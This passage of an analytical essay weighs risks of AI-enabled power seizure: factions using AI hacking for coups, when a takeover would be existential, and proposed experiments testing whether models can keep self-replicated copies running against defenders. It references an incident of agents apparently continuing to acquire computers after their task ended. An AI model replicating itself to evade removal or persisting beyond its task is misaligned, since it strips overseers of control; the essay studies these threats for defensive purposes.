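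Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they hold it back when something seems wrong. He therefore objects to treating the danger as a fixed probability. This is a fair criticism of anyone who quotes Carlsmith's 5% as if it were a property of the technology. It is less reassuring about the least careful developer, who may not take these precautions.

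### A government or company that hacks its way to dominance

A small group of people could also seize power using an AI that does exactly what they tell it. Unlike an escaped AI, a government already has data centres, soldiers and legal authority, and it does not have to hide its electricity use.

AI hacking might help a country read its rivals' communications, sabotage their AI projects and disable their weapons before they could respond. A faction within a government might use similar methods at home, spying on opponents and cutting off the communications of army units that would resist a coup. The faction would need far fewer skilled conspirators than in the past, because AI could do work that would once have required hundreds of loyal hackers.

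In January 2026 Amodei named governments and AI companies among those that might use AI to seize power. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him as saying "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me". He was most concerned about China, because it is second only to the United States in AI and already has an autocratic government with high-tech surveillance. He put AI companies in the next tier of risk, though he admitted that this was awkward for the head of one to say. They control large data centres and have the most expertise in using the best models. Their insiders would not have to steal a model or rent computers in secret, so the constraints on an escaped AI would hardly apply to them. According to Rai, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the UN Security Council in September that one company, person or country could use powerful AI to impose its interests on others.

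A hacking advantage may not last long enough to let anyone seize power. AISI estimates that open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, and victims can fix a flaw once they discover it. A state would have to use its few months' lead to gain a more durable advantage, such as control of its rivals' computing power or armed forces.

Nuclear weapons make trying to dominate the world by hacking very dangerous. To dominate another nuclear power, an attacker would have to disable almost all of its weapons at once, including those on submarines that are hard to find and rarely in contact with anyone. If it missed even a few, the victim could destroy several of the attacker's cities. The overconfidence in Schneider and colleagues' wargame suggests a government might try anyway, so such an attempt might be more likely to end in nuclear war than in domination.

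Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* compares several ways that people could cause an existential catastrophe with highly capable AI. It rates a permanent, expanding totalitarian state as having low plausibility and moderate to high severity, and war as having moderate plausibility and high severity. Martin says the underlying scores come from initial intuition, not rigorous analysis, so they give only a rough ranking. But the low plausibility rating rests on sensible reasoning. Totalitarian states are rare, and a modest rise in authoritarianism is much more likely than a single regime that controls everyone.

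Martin also describes a less direct route, in which governments introduce mass surveillance to stop small groups from using dangerous AI and then never give it up. Tools that let a government find attackers before an attack would also let it find its critics. Fear of AI hacking could help justify this surveillance even if no hacker ever caused a catastrophe.

### When dominance would count as existential

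Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. A takeover would meet that definition only if a regime or group controlled nearly everyone, prevented most of what people could otherwise achieve, and stayed in power permanently. A coup in one country, however brutal, would not meet it if the rest of the world remained free and the regime eventually fell.

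A world government is unlikely to last forever if it has even a small chance of falling each year. With a 1% chance each year, it would have about a 37% chance of lasting a century, but only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting a thousand years. To have an even chance of lasting a thousand years, it would need to keep the yearly risk below about 0.07%.

Past dictatorships have faced much higher risks than that. Leaders die and their successors quarrel, soldiers refuse to fire on crowds, economies fail, and foreign enemies invade. A regime that ruled the whole world would have no foreign enemies, and AI could reduce some of the other threats, for instance by replacing soldiers who might disobey or watching every potential rival. Hacking would mainly help the group take power, and would do relatively little to help keep it compared with surveillance and automated force.

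A very long-lasting regime might not be an existential catastrophe if it governed well. People disagree about whether a peaceful and prosperous world that could never change its rulers would be a terrible loss. Sienicki and Sienicki would count it as permanent human disempowerment, but someone who cares mainly about welfare might not mind it. This dispute affects only the mildest cases, because a permanent worldwide tyranny that kept most people in misery would be an existential catastrophe on almost any view.

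A successful takeover by a misaligned AI is more likely to be permanent than one by a human dictator, even if it is harder to carry out with today's systems. The AI would not grow old, and it could run copies of itself instead of relying on ministers who might betray it.

### Experiments on ability and motive

AISI could extend its replication tests by testing the separate skills together. On a large isolated network, researchers would tell a strong model to keep copies of itself running for a month while a security team tried to remove them. The number of copies left at the end would matter more than the number made on the first day. If defenders usually removed every copy within a week, a persistent botnet of the kind Amodei fears would look much less likely. If copies survived even when the defenders knew what to look for, developers would have strong reason to control models with those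 abilities much more tightly.

The experiment should also charge the model for computing power and require it to pass realistic identity checks, since these may stop it. Cloud companies could run drills in which a team secretly rents or takes over a growing number of machines, and the company records how many the team controls before anyone notices.

Motives are harder to test, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. The Decoder reports that METR has called for AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones, including the motives behind the misbehaviour and how training produced them. Ideally, independent researchers would do this work or at least review it. They could rerun an incident like July's with small changes, such as offering the agents a way to keep running after their task ended or telling them plainly to stop. If the agents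 stopped once their task ended or someone objected, they would be a security problem but unlikely to take over the world. If they kept acquiring computers with no task left to complete, that would be much stronger evidence for Carlsmith's fourth claim than anything METR found at OpenAI.

The most useful facts for judging the risk of human misuse are about who has access to the strongest models. Outside inspectors could check how many people at each AI company and government agency can run these models without safeguards, whether any of those people can do so alone, and who would see the records. A coup would need very few conspirators if one executive or general could secretly direct thousands of capable hacking agents. Requiring approval from people in separate organisations for every such use would force a would-be dictator to win over many more people first.
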